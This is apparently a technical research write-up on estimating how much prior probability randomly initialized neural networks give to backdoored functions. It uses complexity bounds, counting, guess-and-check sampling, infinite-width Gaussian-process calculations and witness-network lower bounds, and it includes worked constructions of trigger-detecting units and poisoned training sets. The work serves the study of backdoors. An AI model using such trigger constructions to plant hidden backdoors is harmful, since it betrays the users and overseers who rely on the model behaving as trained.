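The argument applies only if the map from weights to functions is nonlinear and simple to describe, and there are many more weight settings than functions. It does not prove that networks are more likely to compute simple functions, because the bound would also hold if every function were equally likely.

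### Adding a trigger clause

A backdoored function is the clean rule plus a clause such as "if this patch is present, output 3", so its shortest description is longer than the clean rule's by at most the length of that clause. Naming one of the 3.5 million combinations of patch, position and target digit counted earlier takes about 21.7 bits, plus a fixed overhead for the "if". With a equal to 1, the ceiling on the backdoored function's probability is therefore lower than the clean rule's by at most 21.7 bits plus the overhead. The number of images affected doesn't matter, because a patch that changes the labels of a million images doesn't need a longer clause than one that changes ten.

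The length of a clause is harder to measure in practice. Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly used a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression. They write a function as a string of its 128 outputs, split the string into chunks that have not appeared before, and count 7 bits per chunk. "Always 0" has a complexity of 7 bits. Adding the clause "output 1 if the trigger is on" raises this to 21 bits if the trigger is the first or last of the seven inputs, but to 28 bits if it is one of the other five. Random networks give all seven of these backdoors the same prior mass, because the weights on each input have the same distribution. Valle Pérez and colleagues treat the order of the inputs as negligible, which is reasonable when probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude, but an error of 7 bits is too large when a backdoor may add only a few bits.

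Measuring the clause directly, rather than subtracting one total from another, might reduce this error. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* does this in biology. It bounds the chance of moving from one trait to another using the extra information needed to describe the second trait given the first. Nobody seems to have tried this approach on a clean rule and its backdoored version.

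### Why the bound is not an estimate

Even a perfect measure of complexity would give only an upper bound on a function's probability. Dingle and colleagues derive no matching lower bound, so a simple function can still be extremely rare. For example, the backdoor "reverse the output if the trigger is on" has a one-line description, but the neuron cannot implement it, so its probability is zero. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) describes an abundance of simple but improbable outputs as a signature of this kind of bias.

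How close a function's probability comes to the bound depends on how the function was chosen. A function found by drawing random weights is usually close to the bound on a logarithmic scale, because such draws favor probable functions. A function picked from a list of all possible functions is often far below it. Backdoors are chosen in the second way, since the researcher specifies the trigger and the target before drawing any weights. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* finds that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Simple inputs are scarce, so the total probability of these outputs is small, but a particular backdoor could still be one of them.

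The bound is more useful combined with counting. If a count has established the clean rule's prior mass, an upper limit on the backdoored function's prior mass gives a lower limit on the backdoor cost. This could show, for example, that the backdoor cost is at least 20 bits, but it can't give an upper limit. The lower limit would be approximate, because it depends on the compressor and the fitted values of a and b.

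### Which kind of simplicity

Valle Pérez and colleagues found that probability also fell as other measures of complexity rose, including the number of operations in a function's shortest logical formula and its sensitivity, meaning how often flipping one input bit changes the output. These measures give broadly similar results for random functions but can differ for backdoored ones. Suppose the trigger is ten particular bits all being on, and the clean rule outputs 0 half the time. Adding the clause "or all ten bits are on" adds ten logical operations to the formula. It barely changes the sensitivity, adding at most 0.01 to the average number of single-bit flips that change the output, because a random input is rarely within one bit of the trigger.

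A bias toward short formulas would therefore make long triggers less probable, while a bias toward low sensitivity would hardly affect their probability. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) treats randomly initialized transformers as a prior over Boolean functions and reports that they are biased toward low sensitivity. If this bias matters most in language models, a long trigger phrase may lower a backdoor's prior probability less than the phrase's description length suggests.

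The activation function also affects how complex random networks are. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann et al., 2024) evaluated random two-input networks on a grid and treated each network's output as a grayscale image. It then measured the fine detail in each image using Fourier frequencies, polynomial order and compressibility. Virtually all random ReLU networks were simple, at every depth and weight size tested. ReLU networks can represent complex functions, but this requires precisely adjusted weights, which gradient descent can find but random draws are unlikely to produce. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size.

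Residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass its nonlinearity, kept complexity low with every activation function. Layer normalization removed nearly all the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity even in ReLU networks, though randomly initialized transformers still produced simple sequences. Changing the width made no difference.

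This suggests that a residual ReLU network should assign less prior probability to intricate exceptions than a deep tanh network with large weights. It doesn't show how much a backdoor lowers a function's prior probability, because an average over a whole grid hardly changes when the function misbehaves at a few points. Teney and colleagues also note that different activations produce distinctive patterns that none of their complexity scores capture, and one of these patterns could be a preference for or against triggers.

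### How far counting can go

If k of N draws compute the function, its estimated probability is k/N. When the function is rare, the standard error is roughly 1/√k of the estimate. With k = 100, the error is about 10%, or 0.14 bits. With k = 1, the result is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 40 times lower than the estimate to 5.6 times higher.

Counting can also overestimate the probability of functions that appear only once. In a space of 10³⁸ functions, a huge number are each extremely unlikely, but some of them will turn up in any large sample. A function that appears once in N sampled networks gets an estimated probability of 1/N, which may be far too high. Valle Pérez and colleagues left such functions out of their plots for this reason. Specifying the backdoor before drawing the weights also avoids this problem.

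If a backdoor never appears, the count gives only an upper limit on its prior probability p. The probability of no hits in N draws is (1 − p)ᴺ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. After a billion draws without a hit, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3 in a billion, which means −log₂ p is at least 28 bits. The times in the table assume a computer that tests a million networks per second.

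| Draws without a hit | Prior mass is below | Bits, at least | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 18.3 | 1 second |
| 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 28.3 | 17 minutes |
| 10¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 38.3 | 12 days |
| 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 48.2 | 32 years |

Each additional bit doubles the work, so faster computers extend the range only slowly. A thousandfold speedup adds ten bits.

Counting can set a minimum for how much rarer the backdoored function is than the clean rule, even if the backdoored function never appears. If the clean rule appears 3,000 times and the backdoored function never does, the clean rule is probably at least 3,000/3 = 1,000 times as likely, a difference of log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. This only works if the clean rule is fairly common. An accurate digit classifier would almost certainly never appear in a billion random draws, so the count would give no information about the ratio.

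### Tiny networks as ground truth

Counting requires no assumptions about the network's width, the shape of regions in weight space or the behavior of gradient descent. Where it works, it can serve as a check on methods that make such assumptions. To check a formula for infinitely wide networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew ten million networks with two hidden layers of 784 units and tallied how each one labeled ten images of handwritten digits. The frequencies agreed very closely with the formula. Counting worked for networks this large because ten images have only 1,024 possible yes-or-no labelings, so the common ones turned up many times. A backdoor version of this experiment could use five clean images and the same five images with a patch.

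Checking every setting of a small network's binary weights avoids sampling error. Pakman and colleagues point out that this is infeasible for networks like theirs, the smallest of which has about 76,000 weights. But 25 binary weights have only 33.6 million settings, and a computer can check them all. This gives the exact prior mass of every function, including backdoored ones with a probability as low as 2^-25.

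The test networks also need to be complicated enough to expose each method's weaknesses. The two-input neuron is useful for finding bugs but too easy for some methods. The weights for each function form a single cone, so straight lines from one trained neuron reach every other neuron that computes the same function. An estimate of the volume around that neuron would cover the function's entire prior mass. The neuron's weighted sums are also exactly normally distributed, so the formula for infinitely wide networks would be exact. Adding a hidden layer removes both advantages. For example, the straight line between a network and its copy with two hidden units swapped may pass through other functions.

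A better test would use a network with a few hidden units, one input as the trigger, and a set of backdoors with prior masses from about 5 to 25 bits. Comparing an estimator's results with the counts across that range would show whether its error grows as functions become rarer. This matters because any function common enough to count is more common than the ones in large models. A 10% error would be only 2.5 bits at 25 bits, but 120 million bits at the 1.2 billion bits estimated for Pythia 31M.

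## Training by guess-and-check

Guess-and-check starts with training data, whereas counting starts with a function and measures how often random weights compute it. A computer draws random weights, runs the network on the training examples, discards the weights if any label is wrong, and repeats until a network gets every label right. The procedure uses no gradient steps, and failed draws don't affect later ones.

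Statisticians call this rejection sampling. Let p be the combined prior mass of all functions that fit the training data, and let f be one of them. The first t draws all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, so the probability that guess-and-check ends with f is

P(f) × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = P(f) / p.

An accepted network is a sample from the Bayesian posterior described in the first section. It therefore fairly represents the networks that fit the data, without any preference that gradient descent might add. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) use the equivalence between guess-and-check and posterior sampling to prove how well such networks generalize.

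The number of draws also gives p, the probability that a random draw fits the data. Finding a fit takes 1/p draws on average, so if N of M draws fit, N/M estimates p. Peleg and Hein use this method for their training sets. With 2,000 accepted networks, the standard error is about 2% of the estimate, or 0.03 bits.

### Comparing accepted networks with trained ones

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) introduced guess-and-check in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* to test whether neural networks need gradient descent to generalize. They compared it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard version of gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. Slides for the group's talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, describe the setup. The network was a LeNet, a small convolutional image classifier, with more than 10,000 weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.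 After fitting 2 to 32 training images, it had to separate two classes of handwritten digits (MNIST) or photographs (CIFAR-10). Guess-and-check and SGD gave comparable accuracy on new images.

Fitting so few images does not guarantee good accuracy on others. Chiang and colleagues point out that the same LeNet can label its whole training set correctly and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Networks trained to fail on held-out data show that such weight settings exist. Guess-and-check could in principle have found them, but it mostly found reasonable classifiers, which suggests that the bad solutions have much less prior mass. These bad solutions are a poor proxy for backdoored networks, though, because they would fail any test of accuracy on clean images.

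Guess-and-check matched SGD only when the researchers compared networks with similar training losses. They first rescaled each layer's weights so that a network could not get a lower loss just by having larger weights. When they did not group networks by loss, SGD did much better, since most accepted networks had higher losses. Scherlis and Belrose also note that the tasks were very simple.

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced the match to a poor starting point for SGD. Their main experiment used eight training images each of MNIST zeros and sevens. For each method and weight distribution, they collected 2,000 LeNets that fit all 16 images and tested them on the 2,008 zeros and sevens in the test set. With weights uniform on [−1, 1], SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy and guess-and-check 82.8%. With Kaiming initialization, a standard method that scales each layer's weights to its size,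 SGD rose to 96.3%, while guess-and-check did not improve.

Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network, so its scores are large too. By the time SGD gets every training label right, the loss is tiny and the gradients have nearly vanished. Training then effectively stops while some images are still close to the boundary between the classes. Guess-and-check avoids this problem because the scale of the weights doesn't affect it, as shown earlier.

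They also ran SGD from 500 networks that guess-and-check had already accepted. These networks made no training errors, but SGD still raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. SGD therefore moves to weights that fit the data and generalize unusually well, which random draws seldom find. The gap between SGD and guess-and-check is wide at 16 training images but generally narrows with more data, as a later section describes. A backdoor probability measured by guess-and-check on so few images describes the prior, and the probability under SGD could well be different.

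### Width and depth

The compute needed for a backdoor experiment depends on how large the network has to be. Peleg and Hein varied the width of their MNIST LeNet from 269 weights to 43,746. As width increased, SGD's accuracy improved, and its networks left more room between the images and the class boundary. Guess-and-check's accuracy stayed about the same, apart from a slight early improvement on CIFAR-10. The probability that a guess fits the training images also stayed constant. If the same is true of triggered images, which nobody has checked, a researcher could measure backdoors in a network of a few hundred weights and expect a similar answer for a wider one.

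Adding layers did make random networks less likely to fit the training images, and those that fit were less accurate on new images. SGD's accuracy stayed level or fell. Because both methods showed the same trend, Peleg and Hein attribute it to the architecture. Their main experiments used at most 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10, although a check with 128 images of zeros and sevens showed the same patterns. Pakman and colleagues, using binary weights and up to 600 images, found that randomly sampled networks did improve with width and that depth had mixed effects.

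A theoretical result from 2025 suggests the opposite about depth. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* analyzes matrix factorization, in which a network learns a hidden matrix as a product of weight matrices. Each training example reveals one weighted sum of the hidden matrix's entries. The test examples are weighted sums that the training examples leave completely undetermined, so a learner can predict them only by favoring simple matrices.

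The paper proves that guess-and-check loses its ability to generalize as the network gets wider. The theorem covers networks with no activation function and those with activations such as tanh, where flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output. In the limit of infinite width, the product of the weight matrices behaves like a matrix of independent normal random numbers. Knowing how it acts on some directions then gives no information about the others, so an accepted network predicts the test examples no better than a single random draw. With normally distributed weights, the difference between the accepted network and the random draw shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent generalizes in a two-layer linear case, so the two methods provably differ in that case.

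Guess-and-check improves with more layers. A product of many random matrices is usually close to a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. If the hidden matrix also has rank one, the probability that an accepted network generalizes badly falls in proportion to one over the depth. The proof requires a linear network and a prior, not used in the width theorem, that fixes the size of the product. The researchers checked the trends for both width and depth on 5-by-5 matrices with 15 training examples. They also tried ReLU networks, but guess-and-check needed too many draws.

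Suppose the trigger for a backdoor in a linear network covers pixels that are blank in every clean image. The network's output on a triggered image is then its output on the clean image plus its response to the patch alone, which the clean data do not determine. The width theorem implies that in a very wide network, fitting more clean images would not make a strong response to the patch any less likely. Whether ReLU classifiers behave similarly is an open question, especially since Peleg and Hein's results on depth contradict the trend in matrix factorization.

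### Accepting on clean images alone

Looking for backdoors takes less compute if the acceptance step leaves out the trigger. For the zeros and sevens, the trigger is a white 3-by-3 patch in one corner and the target class is 7. Guess-and-check runs on 16 clean images until it finds 2,000 networks that fit them. Each network then classifies zeros from the test set with the patch added, and it meets the attack success threshold if it labels enough of them as sevens. The share of networks that meet the threshold estimates P(B | C), where C is the event of fitting the 16 images.

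The count should use the stricter attack success rate, which includes only zeros that the network labels correctly without the patch. The control events described earlier take little extra compute, since they only require running the same networks on other images.

The same networks can be tested with many triggers, because their selection didn't depend on any trigger. Testing every network on a thousand random patches, fixed in advance, would also show how many triggers a typical backdoored network responds to.

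This design cannot measure very small probabilities. If none of the 2,000 networks responds to a given patch, P(B | C) is probably below 3 in 2,000, which corresponds to at least 9.4 bits. Testing a thousand patches gives two million combinations of network and patch, but combinations that share a network are not independent, so they provide less information than two million independent trials would. Detecting a 30-bit backdoor would take about a billion accepted networks, each of which takes many draws to find.

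### Requiring the triggered labels as well

The alternative is to include triggered images in the training set. The set then contains the eight zeros and eight sevens, plus copies of four of the zeros with the patch in the corner and the label 7. A classifier that assigned labels by flipping coins would fit all 20 images once in 1,048,576 draws. It would fit the 16 clean images once in 65,536 draws, and one in 16 of those fits would also get the four triggered labels right. A single run therefore gives both probabilities, and their ratio estimates how likely a classifier that fits the clean images is to fit the triggered ones too.

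At a million networks per second, collecting 2,000 fits to all 20 images would take about 35 minutes. The computer can also reject a network at its first wrong label, so a classifier that labels images by coin flip would need to be checked on only two images on average.

A random network is more likely to fit clean labels than coin flipping is, at least when the training set is large. Coin flipping would need 3.4 × 10³⁸ draws to fit the 128 zeros and sevens in Peleg and Hein's extra check, more than any computer could perform. Digits of the same class look alike, so a random network that labels a few of them correctly tends to label others correctly too. With only a few training images, coin flipping can be more likely to succeed, as Peleg and Hein point out, because random networks tend to give every image the same label, which never fits a training set that contains both classes.

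Triggered labels are probably harder, because the network must label each patched zero 7 while labeling an almost identical image 0. A single neuron without a bias term illustrates the effect. Suppose the squared pixel values of a zero add up to 81 and the patch turns nine blank pixels white, each with value 1. The angle between the two images, treated as vectors of pixel values, is then arctan(3/9), or about 18 degrees. A neuron with independent, normally distributed weights gives them different labels with probability 18/180, or about 10%, compared with 50% for coin flips.

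The cost of all four triggered labels then depends on whether the images switch together:

| Assumption about the four patched zeros | Probability that all four become 7 | Draws needed to fit all 20 images |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 1/16 | 1.0 million |
| Each switches with probability 10%, independently | about 1 in 9,000 | 600 million |
| Each switches with probability 10%, always together | about 1 in 10 | 640,000 |

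All three rows are based on the assumption that the clean labels are as hard to guess as coin flips. The patch adds the same amount to a neuron's sum on every image, which makes the four zeros more likely to switch together, but they differ in how far they are from the boundary. The true value for a single neuron should therefore lie between the last two rows. It could be higher for deep ReLU networks, whose layers tend to make the outputs for similar images even more alike.

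In their slides, Chiang and colleagues compare two decision boundaries, one with more than 10,000 times the volume of the other, and suggest that architecture might make image classifiers inherently fragile. They list this as a question for future work. If fragile boundaries do have more prior mass, small patches should change labels more often, which would make triggered labels easier to produce.

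### Fitting four images without learning the trigger

A network can fit the four triggered images by accident. Its decision boundary might separate these particular zeros from their patched copies, while the patch has no effect on other zeros. Suppose that, among networks that fit the clean images, one in 2¹³ also fits the four triggered labels, but only one in 2³⁰ responds to the patch on every zero. Then only one in 2¹⁷ (about 130,000) of the accepted networks has the backdoor, and using the acceptance rate as the backdoor's prior mass would overestimate that mass by 17 bits.

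More triggered images would screen out these accidental fits, and Buzaglo and colleagues prove how many are enough. Let p̃ be the probability that a random draw from the prior agrees with the target rule on every relevant input. An accepted network has an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of training examples exceeds

[−ln p̃ + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

The proof works for any prior, so we can restrict the prior to networks that already fit the clean images and use triggered zeros as the examples. In the example above, p̃ is 2⁻³⁰, so −ln p̃ is 20.8 nats. About 300 triggered zeros would ensure, with 90% confidence, that an accepted network has an attack success rate above 90%. Fewer might be enough in practice, since the formula gives a number that is sufficient but may not be necessary, but four are very unlikely to be enough.

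A classifier that labeled images by coin flip would need 2³⁰⁰ times as many draws to match 300 extra labels. For a real network, the number of draws stops rising much earlier. A network that sends every triggered zero to class 7 passes no matter how many triggered zeros are tested, so the acceptance rate can't fall below the prior mass of such networks. A researcher could add triggered images one at a time and plot the acceptance rate, which should fall at first and then level off near the backdoor's prior mass. If the 16 clean labels take 16 bits and the backdoor takes 30, the rate would level off at one acceptance in 2⁴⁶ draws. A computer testing a million networks per second would need about two years to find one accepted network.

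With so many images, requiring a network to match every label would also exclude networks that respond to the trigger 95% of the time. The acceptance rule should therefore allow a few errors. Buzaglo and colleagues note that their result extends to this case.

### Clean accuracy

The time needed rises much faster when there are more classes. With ten digits instead of two, fitting 20 labels by random guessing would take about three million years at the same speed. Pakman and colleagues consider guess-and-check infeasible for multiclass problems or larger training sets. For larger sets, Chiang and colleagues used searches that improve one set of weights step by step without gradients. The resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones, but Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis. When a draw depends on earlier draws, the share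 of accepted networks no longer estimates prior mass.

Because the training sets are small, most accepted networks also perform too poorly on the clean task to count as backdoored, even if they respond to a trigger. Accepting only networks with, say, 95% accuracy on new images would fix this, but it would discard many of the fits that took so much compute to find. Improving the networks with SGD would not solve the problem, because they would then reflect SGD's biases as well as the prior.

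In one theoretical setting, enough clean data rules out backdoors. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, consider a student network that exactly reproduces a teacher network's numerical outputs on the training inputs. Above a threshold number of examples, almost every student that fits them agrees with the teacher on all inputs. The threshold is at most the student's weight count, minus the dimension of the set of weight settings that copy the teacher, plus one. If the teacher follows the clean rule, randomly chosen students that fit the data then have no backdoor for any trigger.

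The proof needs activation functions such as tanh, for which a network's outputs on one region of inputs determine its outputs everywhere. ReLU lacks this property. The theorem also needs exact numerical outputs, but a class label only shows which score was highest. Its guarantee therefore doesn't apply to guess-and-check on digit labels, however many clean images are used.

### Random guesses around a pretrained model

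*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) applies random guessing to large language models by starting from pretrained weights. The method adds normally distributed noise to the weights and keeps the versions that do best on a task. For a 7-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle, 5,000 guesses were enough to compete with standard training methods when the best versions' answers were combined by vote. Larger models have a larger share of nearby weight settings that improve on the original.

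*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on grade-school math problems and found improved versions of 12 of 18 models. It then ran the search on nine other behaviors and compared the results with the size of the weight region that produces each behavior. The search succeeded for 17% of the model-behavior pairs with the widest regions and for none of those with the narrowest.

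A backdoor experiment could use the same procedure. It would start with an accurate clean model, add noise, discard versions that lose their clean accuracy, and count how many of the rest respond to a trigger chosen in advance. Every remaining version would be good at the clean task, which removes the main weakness of guess-and-check on 16 images. But the result would depend on the starting model and the amount of noise, so it would measure how common backdoors are near one trained network rather than their prior mass.

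## Calculating the probability for wide networks, and proving lower bounds

Counting and guess-and-check can only measure events common enough to appear in the available draws, which in practice limits them to probabilities above roughly 2⁻⁵⁰. Two mathematical methods can handle much smaller probabilities. The first treats the network as infinitely wide, so that its random outputs follow a known distribution. The second proves a lower bound on a function's prior probability by using a smaller network that computes the same function.

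### Why wide random networks are Gaussian

In a network with one hidden layer and one output, the output is a sum of contributions, one from each hidden unit. On a list of ten images, each hidden unit contributes ten numbers, and these sets of ten are independent draws from the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of their suitably scaled sum approaches a ten-dimensional bell curve as the layer gets wider. A random function whose values on every finite list of inputs follow such a bell curve is called a Gaussian process.

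Radford Neal derived this result for one hidden layer in the 1990s, and *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) extends it to deep networks. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (Hanin, 2021) proves it for a broad range of activation functions and weight distributions. The proof keeps the depth and the numbers of inputs and outputs fixed while the hidden layers get wider.

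The outputs average zero over random weights, so their covariance matrix Σ describes them completely. If the sign of the output is the label, the prior mass of a labeling y₁, …, yₙ (each +1 or −1) is the probability that a correlated Gaussian vector z has that pattern of signs:

P(y₁z₁ > 0, …, yₙzₙ > 0), where z ~ N(0, Σ).

A network with several classes has one output for each. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the same approach still works because the weights leading into different outputs are independent. An image gets the label 3 when the score for 3 is higher than the other nine scores, so the event is still a set of linear inequalities on a Gaussian vector.

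### One image and its triggered copy

For two inputs, the probability has a simple formula. Let ρ be the correlation between the output on an image and the output on its triggered copy. Two Gaussian variables with this correlation behave like the shadows of one randomly pointing arrow on two lines that meet at an angle θ = arccos(ρ). The shadows have opposite signs when the arrow falls in either of two wedges, each of angle θ, so

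P(different labels) = 2θ/2π = arccos(ρ)/π.

| Correlation ρ | Probability of different labels | Backdoor cost for this one pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10.1% | 3.2 bits |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 4.4 bits |
| 0.999 | 1.4% | 6.1 bits |
| 0.9999 | 0.45% | 7.8 bits |

The probability falls slowly as the trigger gets less conspicuous. Raising the correlation from 0.99 to 0.9999 brings it a hundred times closer to 1 but makes a flip only ten times rarer.

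The correlation depends on the architecture as well as the images. In a wide ReLU network without biases, each hidden layer turns a correlation of cos θ into

cos θ + (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π,

which is always higher if the two images differ. For the patched zero from the previous section, a single neuron gives the two images different labels 10.2% of the time. One wide hidden layer lowers this to 9.9%, and ten lower it to about 7.5%. Depth makes this kind of flip less likely, but not by much.

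A formula also exists for three inputs, which is enough to check whether a network responds to one patch in particular. Suppose patches A and B each whiten nine blank pixels of the zero, in different places. For a single neuron, the outputs on the two patched images have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.949 with the output on the original. If the neuron labels the original correctly, the probability that both patches flip the label is

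1/4 + [arcsin(0.9) − 2 arcsin(0.949)]/2π ≈ 3.1%.

About 30% of the neurons that respond to patch A also respond to patch B, compared with 10% if the responses were independent. Requiring that patch B has no effect lowers the probability from 10.2% to 7.2%, which adds only half a bit.

### Many images at once

A backdoor has to work on many images. With n clean images and m triggered ones, its prior mass is the probability of one sign pattern out of the 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ possible in n + m dimensions. No general formula this simple exists beyond three dimensions.

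If every output has variance 1, the output on a triggered image equals ρ times the output on its clean version, plus an independent remainder with standard deviation √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two outputs. At a correlation of 0.99, the remainder's standard deviation is about 0.14, so the label usually flips only if the clean output was close to zero. Flipping every image in a class requires either that all the clean outputs are close to zero or that the remainders are unusually large and have the same sign. Such remainders are much more likely if they are strongly correlated across images. The covariance matrix therefore determines how much the probability falls with each additional triggered image.

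Mingard and colleagues faced the same kind of calculation in even more dimensions. In their main experiment, networks classified digits as even or odd, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They wanted the probability that a random network labels the test images in a particular way, given that it fits the training images. This equals the prior probability of all 10,100 labels divided by that of the 10,000 training labels.

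They estimated both masses with expectation propagation, a standard approximation. It replaces each hard constraint ("this output must be positive") with a bell-shaped factor, then adjusts the factors one at a time so that the mean and variance match what the hard constraint would give. Once the factors stop changing, the product is a Gaussian, and its integral has a formula. A researcher could apply this to backdoors by estimating the mass of the clean labels together with the attacker's triggered labels, and again with the correct triggered labels. The log ratio of the two would measure how much less probable the attacker's labels are than the correct ones.

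The method estimated probabilities far too small to measure by sampling. Mingard and colleagues took the correct test labels, flipped a chosen number of them at random, and estimated the probability of the resulting labeling. The average over all 2¹⁰⁰ labelings is necessarily 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, but individual probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The average log probability fell almost linearly with the number of flipped labels.

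They also found that the errors were nearly independent. Each test image had its own probability of being misclassified, and multiplying these probabilities gave a good prediction of how often particular images were misclassified together. They could only check this for fairly common labelings. None of their images had a trigger, so errors on images with a trigger may not be independent in the same way.

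### How far off the approximation is

Expectation propagation tends to underestimate probabilities. Where the estimates should have summed to about 1 but didn't, Mingard and colleagues multiplied them by a constant. The constant was 3.59 (1.8 bits) for fully connected networks on handwritten digits, 97 (6.6 bits) for a small set of radar measurements, and 115,000 (16.8 bits) for a recurrent network on movie reviews. A constant factor cancels in the ratio of two prior masses, which is one reason they trust the relative probabilities more than the absolute ones.

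The error also seems to grow as probabilities shrink, and this part of the error does not cancel. If every estimate had 20% too many bits, a backdoor that adds 30 bits would appear to add 36.

A check on a small network supports the same conclusion. Mingard and colleagues sampled ten billion random networks with seven binary inputs and kept those that matched a target function on 32 of the 128 input patterns. Expectation propagation gave probabilities close to the sampled ones for the simplest targets, but far too low for more complex ones. For the most complex targets, it never produced the same function twice. A backdoored function is usually more complex than the clean rule, so the method would probably overestimate how much less likely the backdoored function is. The size of that error in a realistic network is unknown.

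Their more accurate alternative treats the labels as the numbers +1 and −1 and fits them by regression, which gives the posterior over outputs an exact formula. But they still had to sample from this posterior and count how often each labeling appeared, so they couldn't measure the probability of very rare labelings.

### What infinite width leaves out

Real networks have layers of finite width. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) suggests that networks in practical use may be very close to the infinite-width limit, but being close overall is weak evidence about the probabilities of rare events. An error of one in a million hardly matters for a label flip with a probability of 10%, but it could be far larger than the probability of a backdoor, which might be 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

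This is a particular concern for backdoors because each hidden unit's share of the output shrinks toward zero as a layer gets wider, so no single unit can act as a trigger detector in the limit. A finite network can have a few unusual units that detect the trigger and override the other units. Such networks are very rare, but so are backdoored networks, so networks with these unusual units could account for much of the backdoor's prior probability. The limit also makes the scores for different classes independent, whereas in a finite network they depend on the same hidden units.

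The calculation describes untrained networks, so it also leaves out feature learning, the way training reshapes the hidden units.

### Lower bounds from smaller networks

The second approach works directly with finite networks. If a small network, called a witness, computes a function, many settings of a larger network compute it too, because part of the larger network can copy the witness while the remaining units don't affect the output. Counting these settings gives a lower bound on the function's prior mass.

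Buzaglo and colleagues do this for networks whose weights take one of Q values, including zero, all equally likely. Suppose the witness has 10 hidden units, the larger network has 1,000, the images have 784 pixels and Q is 16. Ten of the larger network's hidden units copy the witness's, which fixes 784 weights and a bias for each, or 7,850 numbers. The output's bias and its weights from all 1,000 hidden units are also fixed, with 990 of those weights at zero. That makes 8,851 fixed numbers. Each takes its required value with probability 1/16, so the function's prior mass is at least 16⁻⁸⁸⁵¹, or 2⁻³⁵⁴⁰⁴.

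The other 777,150 parameters can take any value, since they only feed units whose output is multiplied by zero. Specifying the whole network exactly would take about 3.1 million bits, but the function is far more probable than any single weight setting because so many settings compute it.

A backdoored function needs a slightly larger witness. On black-and-white images, one ReLU unit can detect an all-white 3-by-3 patch. It adds up the nine pixels and subtracts 8, so its output is 1 if all nine are white and 0 otherwise. If its weight to the output is large enough to outweigh the rest of the witness, the unit creates the backdoor. Adding this unit fixes 785 more numbers, which lowers the bound by 3,140 bits.

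Nearly all of that comes from setting the weights on the other 775 pixels to zero. A convolutional network doesn't need these zero weights, because each filter covers only a small area. Buzaglo and colleagues give a version of their bound for such networks. With one layer of 3-by-3 filters feeding the output, the detector is one extra filter with nine weights and a bias, and it lowers the bound by only 40 bits, even though the function is the same.

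### Weights that vary continuously

Most weight distributions are continuous, so an exact copy of a witness has probability zero, and the proof has to allow each weight a range of values around its target. Buzaglo and colleagues do this for two-layer networks, if the training images stay at least a minimum angle away from the witness's internal boundaries. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the result to ReLU networks of any depth, with weights drawn uniformly between −M and M.

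They start with a witness that has w units per layer, and place it inside a network of width W and depth D. If the witness has fewer layers, they add layers that pass its signals along unchanged. They then divide the larger network's weights into three groups:

- Weights that copy the witness must stay within a small distance ρ of its values.
- Weights from the copied units (or the input) into the spare units must be close to zero, and the spare units' biases must be close to −M. This keeps every spare unit switched off.
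- Weights leading out of the spare units can take any value, because those units always output zero.

With p inputs and s outputs, the first two groups together contain

Wp + (D − 1)Ww + DW + sw

numbers. Each one costs at most log₂ q bits, where q measures how precisely the weights have to be set. When p and s are fixed, the negative log of the prior mass is therefore at most of order w × W × D × log q.

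The bound covers every function within a small tolerance of the witness. For classification, the witness's score for the correct label must exceed the others by a fixed margin, so that small changes in the weights do not change any label. In general, log q grows in proportion to the witness's depth, because small errors can multiply from layer to layer. Madhow and Wang show that log q grows much more slowly for witnesses that limit this error growth.

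### Detecting a trigger or memorizing labels

The formula also shows how many more weights must be constrained to add a detector. Adding k units to every layer of the witness increases the count by k × [(D − 1)W + s]. These are the weights leading out of the new units, which were unconstrained when the units were switched off. The patch detector needs only one unit per layer, since the units in later layers just pass along the signal from the first. It therefore adds about W × D constrained weights, however many triggered images it has to handle.

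For comparison, to study what happens when m training labels are wrong, Madhow and Wang construct a witness that follows the clean rule everywhere except on those m examples. For each wrong label, four ReLU units produce a narrow spike that is nonzero only when the first input coordinate is very close to that example's value. Each layer handles about m/D examples, while other units carry the first coordinate forward and keep a running total of the corrections. This adds 2 + 2s + 4⌈m/D⌉ units to each layer, so for large m the number of extra constrained weights is of order W × m.

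For a network with 1,000 units in each of ten layers and ten outputs, the two constructions compare as follows:

| Poisoned examples | Extra constrained weights, detector | Extra constrained weights, memorizing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,010 | 234,260 |
| 100 | 9,010 | 558,620 |
| 1,000 | 9,010 | 3,802,220 |

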